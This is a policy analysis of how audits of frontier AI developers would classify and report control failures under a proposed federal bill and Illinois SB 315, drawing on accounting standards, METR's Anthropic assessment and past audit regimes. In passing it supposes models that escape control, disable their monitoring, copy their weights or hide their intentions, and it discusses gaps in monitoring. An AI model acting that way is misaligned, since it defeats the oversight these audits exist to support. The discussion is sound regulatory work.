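The labels would also have fewer consequences than in accounting, where only a material weakness forces an adverse opinion and has to appear in the auditor's public report. Under the bill, all three kinds of problem go into the same report, and an IVO could apparently report a material weakness and still conclude that the developer's safeguards were adequate. A short list of problems wouldn't show that the developer has few, because the IVO only has to report the ones it identified. The PCAOB prevents a similar misreading by forbidding auditors to state that they found no lesser deficiencies, since they don't have to look for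 them.

The Under Secretary could fill these gaps with rules. The bill calls for minimum requirements for IVO assessments within 180 days of enactment, which could include definitions.

### What the rules would have to settle

An accountant always asks what could be wrong in the accounts. The rules would need to give an IVO an equivalent event to look for, and there are at least four candidates:

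| Possible replacement for the misstatement | Advantage | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| A catastrophe | It is the harm that the bill is meant to prevent | It is so rare that almost any weakness would look unimportant |
| Mitigation below the acceptable level | It follows the bill's wording | The IVO would have to redo its benefit and risk estimates for every finding |
| A serious safety failure, such as theft of the weights | People can observe it, and it often comes before a catastrophe | Someone has to decide which failures to include |
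| A breach of the developer's framework | It is the easiest to prove | The developer wrote the framework |

The choice can decide the result. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that someone tries to steal Model R's weights this year, and a 20 percent chance that the attempt gets past Developer A's controls. Suppose also that a theft would lead to a catastrophe 1 percent of the time. The chance of a theft is then

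0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06

or 6 percent, which an assessor might well call a reasonable possibility. The chance of a catastrophe is

0.06 × 0.01 = 0.0006

or about 1 in 1,700, which most accountants would call remote. The same controls would have a material weakness if the event was the theft and none if it was the catastrophe. A safety failure is the better choice because an assessor can learn something about the first two numbers from logs, drills and past attacks. Nobody can learn much about the third.

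The federal bill's definition of a critical safety incident already lists some of these failures. It includes any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of a model, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Illinois definition includes these two only if they cause death or injury, so an assessor who used it would again be looking for something very rare. However, the federal list covers customer misuse only after harm has happened, so it would omit a model that taught someone to make a pathogen they hadn't yet used.

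The rules would also have to define how large an event must be to count. Accountants often start from a percentage of profit, so an error of $5 million might be material at a small company and trivial at a giant one. This would be a bad approach to public safety, since 60 deaths are just as serious when the developer earns $100 billion. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk provides a fixed minimum, such as more than 50 deaths, but no maximum. An accountant usually knows that a company can't overstate an account by more than the amount recorded in it, but an IVO has no such figure for a pandemic. The IVO can still consider how much the fault exposes, for example how many agents use the model and which systems they can reach.

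The hardest part is deciding what probability is "reasonable" for a rare and extreme event. One approach would be to keep the expected harm constant. If a 1 in 20 chance of 50 deaths counts, the expected harm is 2.5 deaths, and the equivalent chance for a pandemic that kills a million people is 1 in 400,000. No assessor could tell from approval records and test results whether the true chance was 1 in 400,000 or 1 in 40,000. But a fixed line at 1 in 20 would be reckless, because it would treat a 4 percent chance of a million deaths as remote. The rules could instead require assessors to accept a lower probability as reasonable when the harm could be worse, and give examples. Assessors could apply that standard, although it would be less exact than a formula.

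### Material deviations

Compliance auditors look for "material deviations" instead. In Illinois, these are deviations from section 10, and under the federal bill, they are deviations from the developer's framework. Neither text defines the term. The federal bill defines a "material modification" of a framework as a significant change, so a material deviation is probably a significant departure.

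A deviation is something the developer did or failed to do, while a material weakness is a way something could go wrong. A developer can have either one without the other. If its framework lets engineers choose who approves their access to model weights, and they all follow the procedure, the developer hasn't deviated from the framework, but its controls may have a material weakness. If one team skips a required test of a small model that can't do anything dangerous, an auditor might still call this a material deviation because the rule was important.

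Illinois auditors will therefore have to decide what makes a deviation material. They could consider how important the broken rule was, how often the company broke it, whether managers knew, or how much danger the breach could have caused. The last test would bring the term closer to "material weakness" and be the most useful to someone worried about safety. But an auditor who used only that test would overlook a company that kept ignoring its own rules until a breach could have caused serious harm.

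A material deviation doesn't require a negative verdict, because the statute doesn't link the two. An auditor could report three material deviations and still write that the developer had substantially complied. Readers should look at the deviations before accepting the verdict.

### A possible definition

The following definition is an illustration and doesn't come from any law or standard:

A developer has a material weakness when a deficiency in its controls over catastrophic risk, or a combination of deficiencies, leaves a reasonable possibility that it will not prevent a serious safety failure, or will not detect one in time to stop a catastrophe. A serious safety failure happens when someone copies or alters a dangerous model's weights without permission, when a model escapes its developer's control or disables its monitoring, when a model gives someone substantial help with an attack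 that could cause a catastrophe, or when a developer uses or releases a model without noticing that it has crossed a danger threshold. The worse the possible catastrophe, the smaller the chance that counts as a reasonable possibility. An assessor who finds a material weakness must not conclude that the developer's safeguards are adequate.

Under this definition, every developer might have a material weakness. Perhaps no company can reliably keep out the best government hackers, and nobody knows a dependable way to tell whether a very capable model is hiding its intentions. If every report found a material weakness, the term would no longer help readers distinguish careful companies from careless ones. Assessors would do better to separate the weaknesses a developer could fix now from those nobody yet knows how to fix. Loosening the definition until most companies passed would be worse than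 leaving it alone, because the danger would still exist.

The last sentence of the definition may also conflict with the bill. Under the bill's benefit-risk test, a very useful model could pass despite a serious weakness in its controls, and the Under Secretary's rules couldn't override a statutory test. Congress would probably have to change the bill to make a material weakness decisive, as it is in accounting. If it doesn't, the rules could require an assessor to explain why the safeguards are adequate despite the weakness.

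Treating catastrophic risk as a matter of controls is also a problem because an AI developer might carry out every known control perfectly and still have a dangerous model, if the control it needs doesn't exist yet. In accounting, a company that wants correct accounts knows roughly which controls it needs. The PCAOB counts a missing control as a deficiency if the company needs it to meet its objective. Under that rule, an assessor could report that the developer lacks a method nobody has invented. It would be odd to call this a deficiency in the developer's procedures, but it would be much worse for the assessor to report no weaknesses in the controls when nobody could control the model.

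Two assessors could still disagree about what is "reasonable", "serious" or "substantial". Accountants have the same problem, but they can learn from decades of practice and from companies that later had to correct their accounts. In 2004, when the current system was new, the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 2* explained the definitions of significant deficiency and material weakness in 24 numbered paragraphs and gave worked examples of both in an appendix. An AI regulator could do the same, and ten good examples would probably help assessors more than a longer definition.

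Until rules define the term, an IVO should state in its report the definition it used. Accountants already have to include theirs in any report that gives an adverse opinion because of a material weakness. If two IVOs used different definitions, readers could then at least see why one found a material weakness and the other didn't.

### Three findings at Developer A

Suppose an assessor applies this definition to three findings at Developer A, and an Illinois auditor considers the same facts:

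| Finding | Assessor's classification | Material deviation in Illinois? |
|---|---|---|
| Staff reviewed one alert late | Deficiency | No |
| Staff used Model R with a new tool before the required assessment | Material weakness | Yes |
| The monitoring logs have gaps, and an assessor approves her own work | Two significant deficiencies that combine into a material weakness | The gaps, perhaps; the self-approval, no |

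#### One late alert

Developer A's framework requires a person to review every alert within four hours. Of the 60 alerts in the random sample, one waited 31 hours because a reviewer fell ill and nobody took over her queue. An agent had triggered that alert by trying to open a folder it wasn't allowed to use, and the system had blocked the attempt automatically. The assessor rereads the evidence and agrees with the company that the attempt was harmless.

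The assessor can't classify the problem by its harmless outcome alone, because the next late alert could be about a theft. The assessor has to ask whether a serious alert could have waited as long. Developer A sends serious alerts to two people at once, and the assessor finds that staff reviewed all 40 of them on time. The automatic block also compensates for slow review in cases like this one. An auditor can consider a control effective even if it sometimes fails. The late review is a deficiency in operation, and the company should arrange cover for sick staff.

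The classification would change if the assessor learned that nobody reviewed alerts at weekends. That would be a fault in the design, and it would delay serious alerts too. An agent could have up to two days to copy the weights before anyone looked, which would probably be a material weakness even if no agent had ever tried.

An Illinois auditor would have found a deviation from the framework, but hardly a material one. The list of contents wouldn't require the auditor to report it, although it could appear in the assessment of internal controls.

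#### A model used before its assessment

The framework also requires an assessment whenever Model R gains a new tool, before anyone uses that tool. On 5 May, engineers added a tool that lets the model run long jobs unattended, and 600 employees began using it. The safety team did not hear about it. In July, the auditor noticed that the model had changed five times but had been assessed only four times, and the team carried out the missing assessment on 14 July, ten weeks late. In that assessment, Model R completed 44 of the 100 hacking tasks, below the danger threshold of 50.

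Severity depends on what could have happened, so Developer A's managers can't show there was no problem by pointing to a result they didn't know in May. Model R had reached 48 in the auditor's tests and was still improving, so a new tool could easily have taken it past 50. It was also the company's most capable known model and ran code on the company's systems. Developer A could have unknowingly used a model that had crossed the threshold for ten weeks, which is one of the serious safety failures in the definition.

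The monitor doesn't compensate for this. It might catch an agent copying a forbidden file, but it doesn't measure whether the model could now carry out a harder attack. Like the finance director's monthly review, the monitor isn't precise enough to catch what the first control missed.

The assessment was missed because the tools team had no instruction to inform the safety team about changes, so another could be missed with the next tool. The assessor therefore finds a fault in the control's design as well as a missed assessment, and classifies the problem as a material weakness. If managers had known about the requirement and decided to skip it, the assessor would also have to question the other controls those managers could override.

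The finding would be less serious for a weak model. If Model R had never completed more than 12 of the 100 tasks and the new tool only formatted documents, the model would have been very unlikely to cross the threshold. The assessor might then report a significant deficiency, because the board should still know that teams can change a model without telling anyone.

In Illinois this is very likely a material deviation, since section 10 requires a developer to comply with its own framework. Developer A could also truthfully describe its four assessments for the first half of the year in its summaries of internal-use risk, which are normally due every three months, and state officials would have no way of knowing that there should have been a fifth.

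#### Log gaps and self-approval

The last finding combines two problems. Developer A lost the monitoring logs for about a quarter of Model R's sessions because of a storage fault. The monitor still raised alerts during those sessions, but the safety team couldn't search the records later for signs that the model was more capable than its assessment had suggested. Separately, the employee who assesses Model R also approves her own assessments. The framework requires an approval but doesn't require it to come from someone else.

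Developer A could argue that the gaps matter less if the assessments are sound, and that a mistaken assessment matters less if the logs would reveal it. An assessor who examined the two problems separately might accept both arguments and report two significant deficiencies.

A rough calculation shows that the arguments fail when combined. Suppose 1 assessment in 20 seriously understates what Model R can do. An independent approver would catch 80 percent of these mistakes. A search of complete logs would catch 80 percent of the rest, but only 60 percent if a quarter of the logs were missing.

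| State of the controls | Chance that a given assessment is wrong and nobody notices | Chance of at least one in five assessments |
|---|---|---|
| Both work | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.2% | 1% |
| Only the logs have gaps | 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.4% | 2% |
| Only the independent approver is missing | 0.05 × 0.2 = 1% | 5% |
| Both problems | 0.05 × 0.4 = 2% | 10% |

Together, the two problems make an unnoticed mistake about ten times as likely as it would be if both controls worked. The real figure could be higher, because the calculation assumes the controls fail independently. If the employee also decides which logs to search, she may overlook the same thing twice. If she wanted to hide a bad result, she could say the evidence must have been in the missing logs.

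Nobody would know these percentages precisely, but an assessor can see without them that each control was the backup for the other. A prudent official probably wouldn't accept a 10 percent chance of misjudging a model that may be close to a danger threshold, so the assessor reports a material weakness. Either repair would help, but adding a second approver would help more and might take only a few days of someone's time.

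An Illinois auditor might not reach the same result. The gaps could be a material deviation if the framework requires complete logs. The self-approval isn't a deviation, because the employee followed the framework. An auditor who considered only deviations would therefore never consider the two problems together. The auditor could report the combination in the detailed assessment of internal controls, but SB 315 doesn't require the auditor to consider how two problems affect each other.

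### How the licensing rule affects what IVOs report

The federal bill would give an IVO its own reason to report findings like these. If a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards, the IVO loses its licence, even if no catastrophe has happened, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer didn't carry out. The IVO also has to show that the failure wasn't due to any deficiency in its own work.

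Suppose an IVO reports the log gaps and the self-approval, and recommends reliable storage and a second approver. Developer A fixes the storage but doesn't appoint the approver. A year later, it emerges that Model R had crossed the danger threshold unnoticed, and the Under Secretary finds that its safeguards were unacceptable. The IVO keeps its licence if it can show that a second approver would have prevented the problem. If it had only mentioned the self-approval to a manager in conversation, it would have no protection, so it has a strong reason to report problems in writing.

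The rule also gives the IVO a reason to recommend too much. If Developer A carried out every recommendation and Model R still failed, the IVO would lose its licence, even if its advice had seemed sensible at the time. It might therefore ask for three approvers when two would do. The IVO would be even safer recommending something so expensive that the developer would probably refuse. The developer would then be to blame for any failure, although a cheaper remedy might have prevented it.

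When nobody knows how to fix a problem, reporting it isn't enough to protect the IVO, because the IVO must also recommend adequate actions. The only adequate recommendation might be to restrict the model or stop using it. The public may need to hear this, but an IVO whose client picks and pays it may hesitate to write it. An IVO that doesn't report the problem risks losing its licence only if someone later discovers the problem.

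Under this rule, the IVO is equally protected whether it calls a problem a material weakness or a deficiency, as long as it reports the problem and recommends an adequate remedy. Developer A would much prefer "deficiency" in a public report, and the IVO would lose no protection by agreeing. IVOs might then report hardly any material weaknesses, however serious the problems were.

The bill's list of reasons for revoking a licence isn't exhaustive, so the Under Secretary could add another in the rules, such as repeatedly understating how serious problems are. Officials would then need to compare an IVO's labels with the evidence in its unredacted reports, which they could do without waiting for a model to fail.

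## What follows a finding, and who may read it?

Suppose an IVO reports that Developer A has a material weakness because its engineers gave Model R a new tool before anyone had assessed the risk. To fix this, managers have to change how engineers add tools, and someone outside the company has to check that the change is good enough. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, allows 30 days for the first round of changes and checks.

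### Thirty days at Developer A

If the bill were law and Developer A received the report on 5 September 2028, the latest dates would be:

| Day | Date | What the bill requires | What might happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 September | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time | It recommends software that blocks any new tool until the safety team has assessed it |
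| 14 | 19 September | The developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do | It promises to remind engineers of the rule now and to install the software by March |
| 21 | 26 September | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether this is adequate | The software would be adequate, but relying on a reminder until March is not |
| 30 | 5 October | The developer sends the Under Secretary a post-assessment report and publishes the IVO's report with redactions | Officials learn that the IVO found the plan inadequate |

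The company and officials receive the report at the same time, so the company can't delay it or bargain over the final wording before officials see it. But Section 5 doesn't prohibit the IVO from showing the company a draft beforehand.

The post-assessment report must include the safety framework, the IVO's contact details and a summary of the key findings, with the IVO's opinion on the company's plan. It doesn't have to include the plan. The Under Secretary could therefore read that Developer A's plan is inadequate without seeing the plan. This is probably an oversight, because a developer that responds to a supplemental report must tell the Under Secretary what it will do.

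Developer A also has nine days between the IVO's opinion and the final deadline. It might use them to improve its plan, perhaps by promising to add no tools before March. The IVO doesn't have to give a second opinion, so officials could receive an opinion on a plan that the company has already changed.

A more serious gap is that section 5 does not explicitly require the developer to carry out the recommendations. Developer A has to describe what it intends to do, but that could be very little. It could face a penalty of up to $10 million if its post-assessment report were ten days late, but might face none if it submitted the report on time and rejected most of the IVO's recommendations. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover the "circumstances mandating corrective action", so the strength of the system depends largely on rules that have not been written yet.

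The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to check whether Developer A had installed the software. Otherwise, the IVO's next regular report would be due within six months, and its list of contents doesn't include progress on earlier recommendations. A careful IVO would still add a table showing the status of each one.

### When 30 days is too long

If an IVO found evidence of an imminent catastrophic risk too urgent for this timetable, such as Model R copying itself to outside servers, it would have to refer the risk to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and within 72 hours.

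The referral doesn't stop the model, but the Secretary can issue an emergency order that suspends or restricts its development, deployment or internal use. The order takes effect when officials serve it on the developer. It can be narrow, so the Secretary could, for example, let Developer A's staff keep using Model R to summarise documents but forbid them to let it run code. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but doesn't need the Under Secretary's agreement. The order must describe any corrective action that could remove the danger, but the Secretary can issue it even if no such action exists.

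The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is any foreseeable and material risk of a catastrophe, so a model with inadequate safeguards arguably poses a present risk even if the harm is years away. On that reading, an IVO would have to refer every model it found inadequate. Lawmakers more likely meant a catastrophe that could happen soon. An IVO in doubt should probably refer the matter, because it can lose its licence for failing to meet its obligations, and the Secretary can decide to take no action.

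If a developer commits an ordinary violation, such as refusing to hand over logs, the IVO may refer it to the US Attorney General and to any state attorneys general who have opted in. Referral is optional and has no deadline.

### Recommendations in Illinois

Section 10 of SB 315 has no comparable cycle, at least in the amendment filed in the Illinois General Assembly in May 2026. The auditor recommends how the developer can improve its compliance, and the developer publishes the report. The developer doesn't have to answer the recommendations, and the auditor doesn't have to judge any answer. The federal compliance audit lacks these steps too. Developers should check the final Illinois wording in Public Act 104-0538 before relying on any detail of the amendment.

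Next year's auditor could check what happened to the recommendations, but it may be a different firm, and the list of contents doesn't require a follow-up.

A material deviation in an Illinois report is a probable breach of the statute, so state officials could use the report as evidence against the company. By contrast, an IVO's recommendation may only identify a change the company would be wise to make. But Illinois officials can act on a deviation only if they can read about it, and the company decides what to redact.

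### What the company may redact

Under all three arrangements, the developer has 30 days from receiving the report to publish a redacted copy and a high-level summary.

| | Illinois audit (May amendment) | Federal compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds for redaction | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same, plus risk-prevention mechanisms | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention mechanisms, public safety, national security, personal privacy |
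| Must the public copy describe and justify redactions? | Yes, as far as the reason for secrecy permits | Yes | Yes |
| Review of disputed redactions | None in section 10 | None in section 4 | By the Under Secretary, within 30 days of an official's request |
| How long to keep the unredacted report | While a frontier model is deployed, plus 5 years | The same | At least 5 years, with the supporting materials |

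"Risk-prevention mechanisms" is the most worrying ground for redaction, because most of an IVO's report is about them. Any finding about Developer A's monitoring, good or bad, would describe one. The bill allows redactions in an IVO's report "only to the extent reasonably necessary", so if the IVO found a hole in the monitoring, the developer could justify hiding how to get through it, but not the fact that it exists. The compliance section has no such phrase.

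A lot therefore depends on how the company describes what it took out. Developer A could write:

> Text removed for security reasons.

Or it could write:

> Two sentences were removed because they name the accounts that can switch off the monitor, and an attacker could target those accounts. The auditor's finding that agents can use some of these accounts appears in full.

The second version reveals little to an attacker, and readers can see what kind of fact is missing and that the finding remains.

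The company writes the summary, and most people will read only that. Illinois bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance with their frameworks, and that ban would cover a rosy summary. The federal bill explicitly bans misstatements in developers' transparency reports and post-assessment reports, but not in their summaries of an audit. If an IVO found four material weaknesses and the company's summary mentioned "some opportunities for improvement", it isn't clear that the company would have broken either of the bill's bans.

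Only the Under Secretary, the US Attorney General or an opted-in state attorney general can request a review of the redactions in an IVO's report. During the review, the Under Secretary may privately read the full report. Journalists can't request a review, and neither can the IVO, although it knows better than anyone what was redacted and whether the redactions are fair. If the Under Secretary found a redaction too broad, the published copy would no longer meet the bill's requirements, and the developer would presumably have to replace it or risk a penalty for each day it delayed.

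The retention rules can let an IVO destroy its records years before the developer may discard its compliance report. An IVO that completed its assessment in September 2028 could destroy everything in September 2033. If Developer A withdrew its last frontier model in 2040, it would have to keep its 2028 compliance report until 2045, but not the IVO's interview notes or test results. An investigator in 2044 could therefore read the report's conclusion but be unable to check it.

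### Who may read the full report

| Reader | Illinois audit (May amendment) | Federal compliance audit | IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agency in charge | Redacted copy | Probably unredacted | Unredacted, with supporting materials on request |
| US Attorney General | No specific right | Redacted copy | Unredacted, with supporting materials on request |
| State attorneys general | Redacted copy, for Illinois's own | Redacted copy, if opted in | Redacted copy if opted in; possibly unredacted |
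| Public | Redacted copy | Redacted copy | Redacted copy |

The Illinois agency and attorney general can ask the developer for the report, but they receive it with the same redactions as the public copy. An official who suspects that a company has hidden too much therefore can't check by requesting the report. Yet the amendment also exempts from public-records requests any unredacted audit report that officials hold, along with the auditor's working papers. Lawmakers evidently expected officials to obtain such documents sometimes, perhaps in an investigation.

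The federal text on compliance audits contradicts itself. One clause gives the Under Secretary access to a redacted report. Another requires a developer that redacts what it publishes to send the Under Secretary the unredacted version. The second clause would be pointless if the first limited the Under Secretary to the redacted report, so the Under Secretary would probably see the full report.

For IVO assessments, it is unclear whether state attorneys general will receive the redacted or unredacted version. The developer must send the redacted copy to attorneys general who have opted in, but they may also opt in to receive the reports the IVO submits, which are unredacted. The Under Secretary's rules could settle this.

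The public can't use a Freedom of Information Act request to see what was redacted, because the bill exempts IVO reports and their supporting materials from the Act. The exemption doesn't mention compliance reports, but the Act's general protection for trade secrets and confidential business information would cover much of what a company would want to hide.

### METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic

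METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much a reader can learn from a report whose evidence is mostly secret. It was voluntary and had no statute or framework as its criteria, so it was not an audit. But METR had unusually deep access, and Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), they worked from records and conversations and didn't ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of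 Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so investors also had reason to want the evidence (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. On a simple reading, Anthropic would have been progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's extra help.

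The benchmark figures are public, and they allow several answers:

| How METR measured the speed-up | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's combined benchmark score | 1.9 times (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same score under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| An analysis that included other developers' models | 1.4 times |

If progress is 1.1 times as fast, almost nothing has changed, while at 2.9 times Anthropic is making nearly three years of progress in one. METR settled on "around twice" partly because of other evidence, and reports that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the material was confidential and might help its competitors go faster.

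METR told readers about the gaps in three ways. It opened the report with a summary of the redactions and of both sides' rights. Where a conclusion depended on something hidden, it described the missing evidence in the text. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. These steps only partly worked, because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", as Brinsa reports.

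That is a real drawback here, because METR writes that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. Another team with the same documents might have arrived at 1.4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, lists among METR's central findings that it saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, and regrets a redaction on this point. This finding seems especially hard to take on trust, because whether it is reassuring, alarming or uninformative depends on where METR looked.

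Even so, METR did much better than the law would require of a company. A company could meet the statutory duty to describe the same redactions with a phrase like "details of training methods". METR also told readers how far its conclusions depended on what was missing, which neither the Illinois amendment nor the federal bill requires for redactions.

### Two versions of Anthropic's August report

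On the same day, METR published a second document about Anthropic, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. In its May review, METR had also accepted the company's overall conclusion while criticising the argument for it.

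METR had read a private version of the August report, and Brinsa describes how it differed from the public one. The public version put the speed-up that Anthropic's research got from AI at a substantial amount, though still short of a doubling. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

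No one can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. The public wording may have matched Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the company's doubt. This is worse than an ordinary redaction, which at least shows readers that something is missing. The August report was Anthropic's own, not an auditor's, but developers could easily make the same omission when they summarize their audits. An auditor could guard against this by comparing the summary with the full report before publication and saying publicly if the company had turned "probably not" into "no".

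### Should the evidence be secret?

Anthropic has credible reasons for secrecy. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions. If METR's evidence shows which uses of AI speed up research the most, publishing it could also create a safety risk by helping every other developer go faster, including less careful ones. A company that had no right to redact might never have let METR in.

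The safety argument and the commercial one lead to the same redactions, so an outsider can't tell which motivated the company. Cotra (2026) makes a deeper objection in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. There are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly verify. Cotra argues that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. This seems right, and it is where the comparison with accounting fails. An investor can trust an auditor's opinion without seeing the ledgers because accountants have agreed on how to read them, but there is no agreed way to read the evidence that METR saw. Other researchers can't help develop one if they never see any such evidence.

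On 27 November, the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade asked Anthropic for the unredacted version of METR's report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, wrote in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions, and that the redacted information was highly commercially sensitive and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that the redactions make it hard for others to verify METR's work and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

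The committee's chair replied the same day. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, Byrne (2026) wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy of the report by 11 December. This request is harder to refuse, because sharing the report with a committee that keeps it confidential doesn't speed up anyone's AI development. Anthropic could still worry about leaks, because politicians may have weaker security than METR. But it could reduce that risk by letting a few members or their advisers read the report on its premises, a condition the Illinois and federal texts allow developers to impose on auditors.

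It is probably best to keep this sort of evidence from competitors but not from the officials responsible for public safety. The federal rules for IVOs would do that in the United States. The Illinois rules would leave the state's officials in roughly the position of Byrne's committee, with a serious finding and no right to see the evidence behind it.

### What the auditor risks

When readers can't check the evidence, they need reason to believe the auditor reported it honestly. The FRONTIER Act bans material misrepresentations and omissions only when an IVO makes them knowingly. A careless mistake doesn't violate the ban, however bad the consequences, but it could contribute to the IVO losing its licence. An IVO that lied in a report to the Under Secretary might also face prosecution under the general federal law against false statements to the government.

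The IVO's immunity from lawsuits would leave the victims of a catastrophe with almost no claim against it. If a cyberattack by Model P destroyed $3 billion of property without injuring anyone, none of the owners could sue the IVO, even if it had lied about the model.

Injured people and bereaved families could sue only over willful misconduct. The bill takes its definition from a law that shields makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit. An assessor who hid a failed biological-weapons test to please a client might meet all three conditions, but one who never opened the test results almost certainly would not.

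Some protection makes sense, because a single catastrophe could cost many times what any audit firm is worth, and no insurer is likely to cover that. Without a limit on liability, perhaps only firms with nothing to lose would apply for a licence. But the bill protects negligent IVOs as fully as careful ones, when it could have capped the damages or protected only IVOs that had taken reasonable care.

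The federal bill applies neither the explicit ban nor the immunity to compliance auditors. In Illinois, section 10 forbids misleading statements by developers but doesn't mention statements by auditors. Both kinds of auditor would mostly face the ordinary law of fraud and negligence, and people who rely on an audit they didn't pay for often struggle to win such cases.

Secrecy further strengthens the immunity. A bereaved family couldn't demand any of the IVO's documents until the IVO had a chance to get the case dismissed. Until then, the family would have to build its case from the redacted report, the developer's summary, and whatever officials or employees chose to reveal.

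## Do mandatory audit reports find the problems they should?

Readers who can't see an auditor's evidence can still consider how reliable audit reports have been elsewhere. No frontier developer has yet had a mandatory audit, but four older audit regimes have produced enough reports for researchers to check.

| Regime | What the auditor examines | Who chooses the auditor | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
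| US financial controls, since 2004 | Controls that keep a company's accounts correct | The company | The auditor's opinion and any material weaknesses |
| EU Digital Services Act, first reports in 2024 | Whether a very large platform or search engine meets its duties under the Act | The company | The report, with redactions |
| US Federal Trade Commission orders, since 2011 | The privacy programme of a company accused of breaking the law | The company, with the Commission's approval | A heavily redacted report |
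| New York City's Local Law 144, since July 2023 | Whether hiring software favours some races or one sex | The employer | A summary on the employer's website |

In all four, the company being examined normally pays.

### Financial controls

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required US public companies and their auditors to report each year on whether the company's controls over its accounts work. Nobody has a complete list of the material weaknesses in these controls, so researchers can't directly count how many the reports miss. *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (Rice and Weber, 2012) instead studied companies that later restated (publicly corrected) their accounts because of errors caused by weak controls, so every company in the sample had a weakness to report.

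Rice and Weber found that only 32.4 percent of the companies had reported a control weakness while their accounts were wrong. The others, and their auditors, had reported that the controls were effective. The share that reported a weakness fell over the years studied.

This doesn't mean that the reports miss two thirds of all weaknesses, because the sample excludes companies that reported a weakness, fixed it and never published wrong accounts. Weaknesses are also easier to recognise once the accounts have turned out to be wrong. But in about two thirds of these cases, investors didn't get the warning they needed.

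Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money, were large, or paid their auditor more for services other than the audit. They were more likely to report one if the auditor put in more effort, or if the auditor or the managers had recently changed. These are correlations, but we would expect them if incentives affect what auditors and managers find or disclose.

A later study by Rice, Weber and Wu, described in the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, looked at what happened to the companies afterwards. Of 659 that restated their accounts between late 2004 and 2010, 134 had reported material weaknesses beforehand, and another 314 acknowledged weaknesses only when they restated. Thus 30 percent of the companies that ever acknowledged a weakness had reported one before restating.

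Companies that gave a warning were generally punished more. Class-action lawsuits against them were 5 to 10 percent more likely, their top managers were 15 to 26 percent more likely to leave, and action by the Securities and Exchange Commission was about 6 percent more likely. The researchers controlled for the size of the error, among other things. Their explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't easily claim later that they didn't know about it.

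More recent counts don't show whether reporting has improved, because they don't measure how many weaknesses went unreported. KPMG (2025) found material weaknesses in 279 of 3,502 annual reports for 2023/2024, or 8 percent, and Jenkins (2025) reports that restatements rose from 434 in 2023 to 479 in 2024.

Of the four regimes, financial auditing most resembles frontier audits in its methods and vocabulary. But many of an accountant's mistakes eventually come to light when a company restates its accounts. Frontier developers have no regular equivalent of a restatement, so a bad audit could go unnoticed for much longer.

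### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires a yearly audit of any platform or search engine with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Its list of what the report must contain is better than the Illinois one in some ways. It includes the period covered and a declaration of the auditor's interests, as well as the methods and findings. A separate EU regulation provides a template and requires auditors to state their criteria. A platform that rejects a recommendation must publish its reasons.

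The auditor gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", both on individual duties and overall. KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the first two rounds:

| Opinions on individual duties | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |

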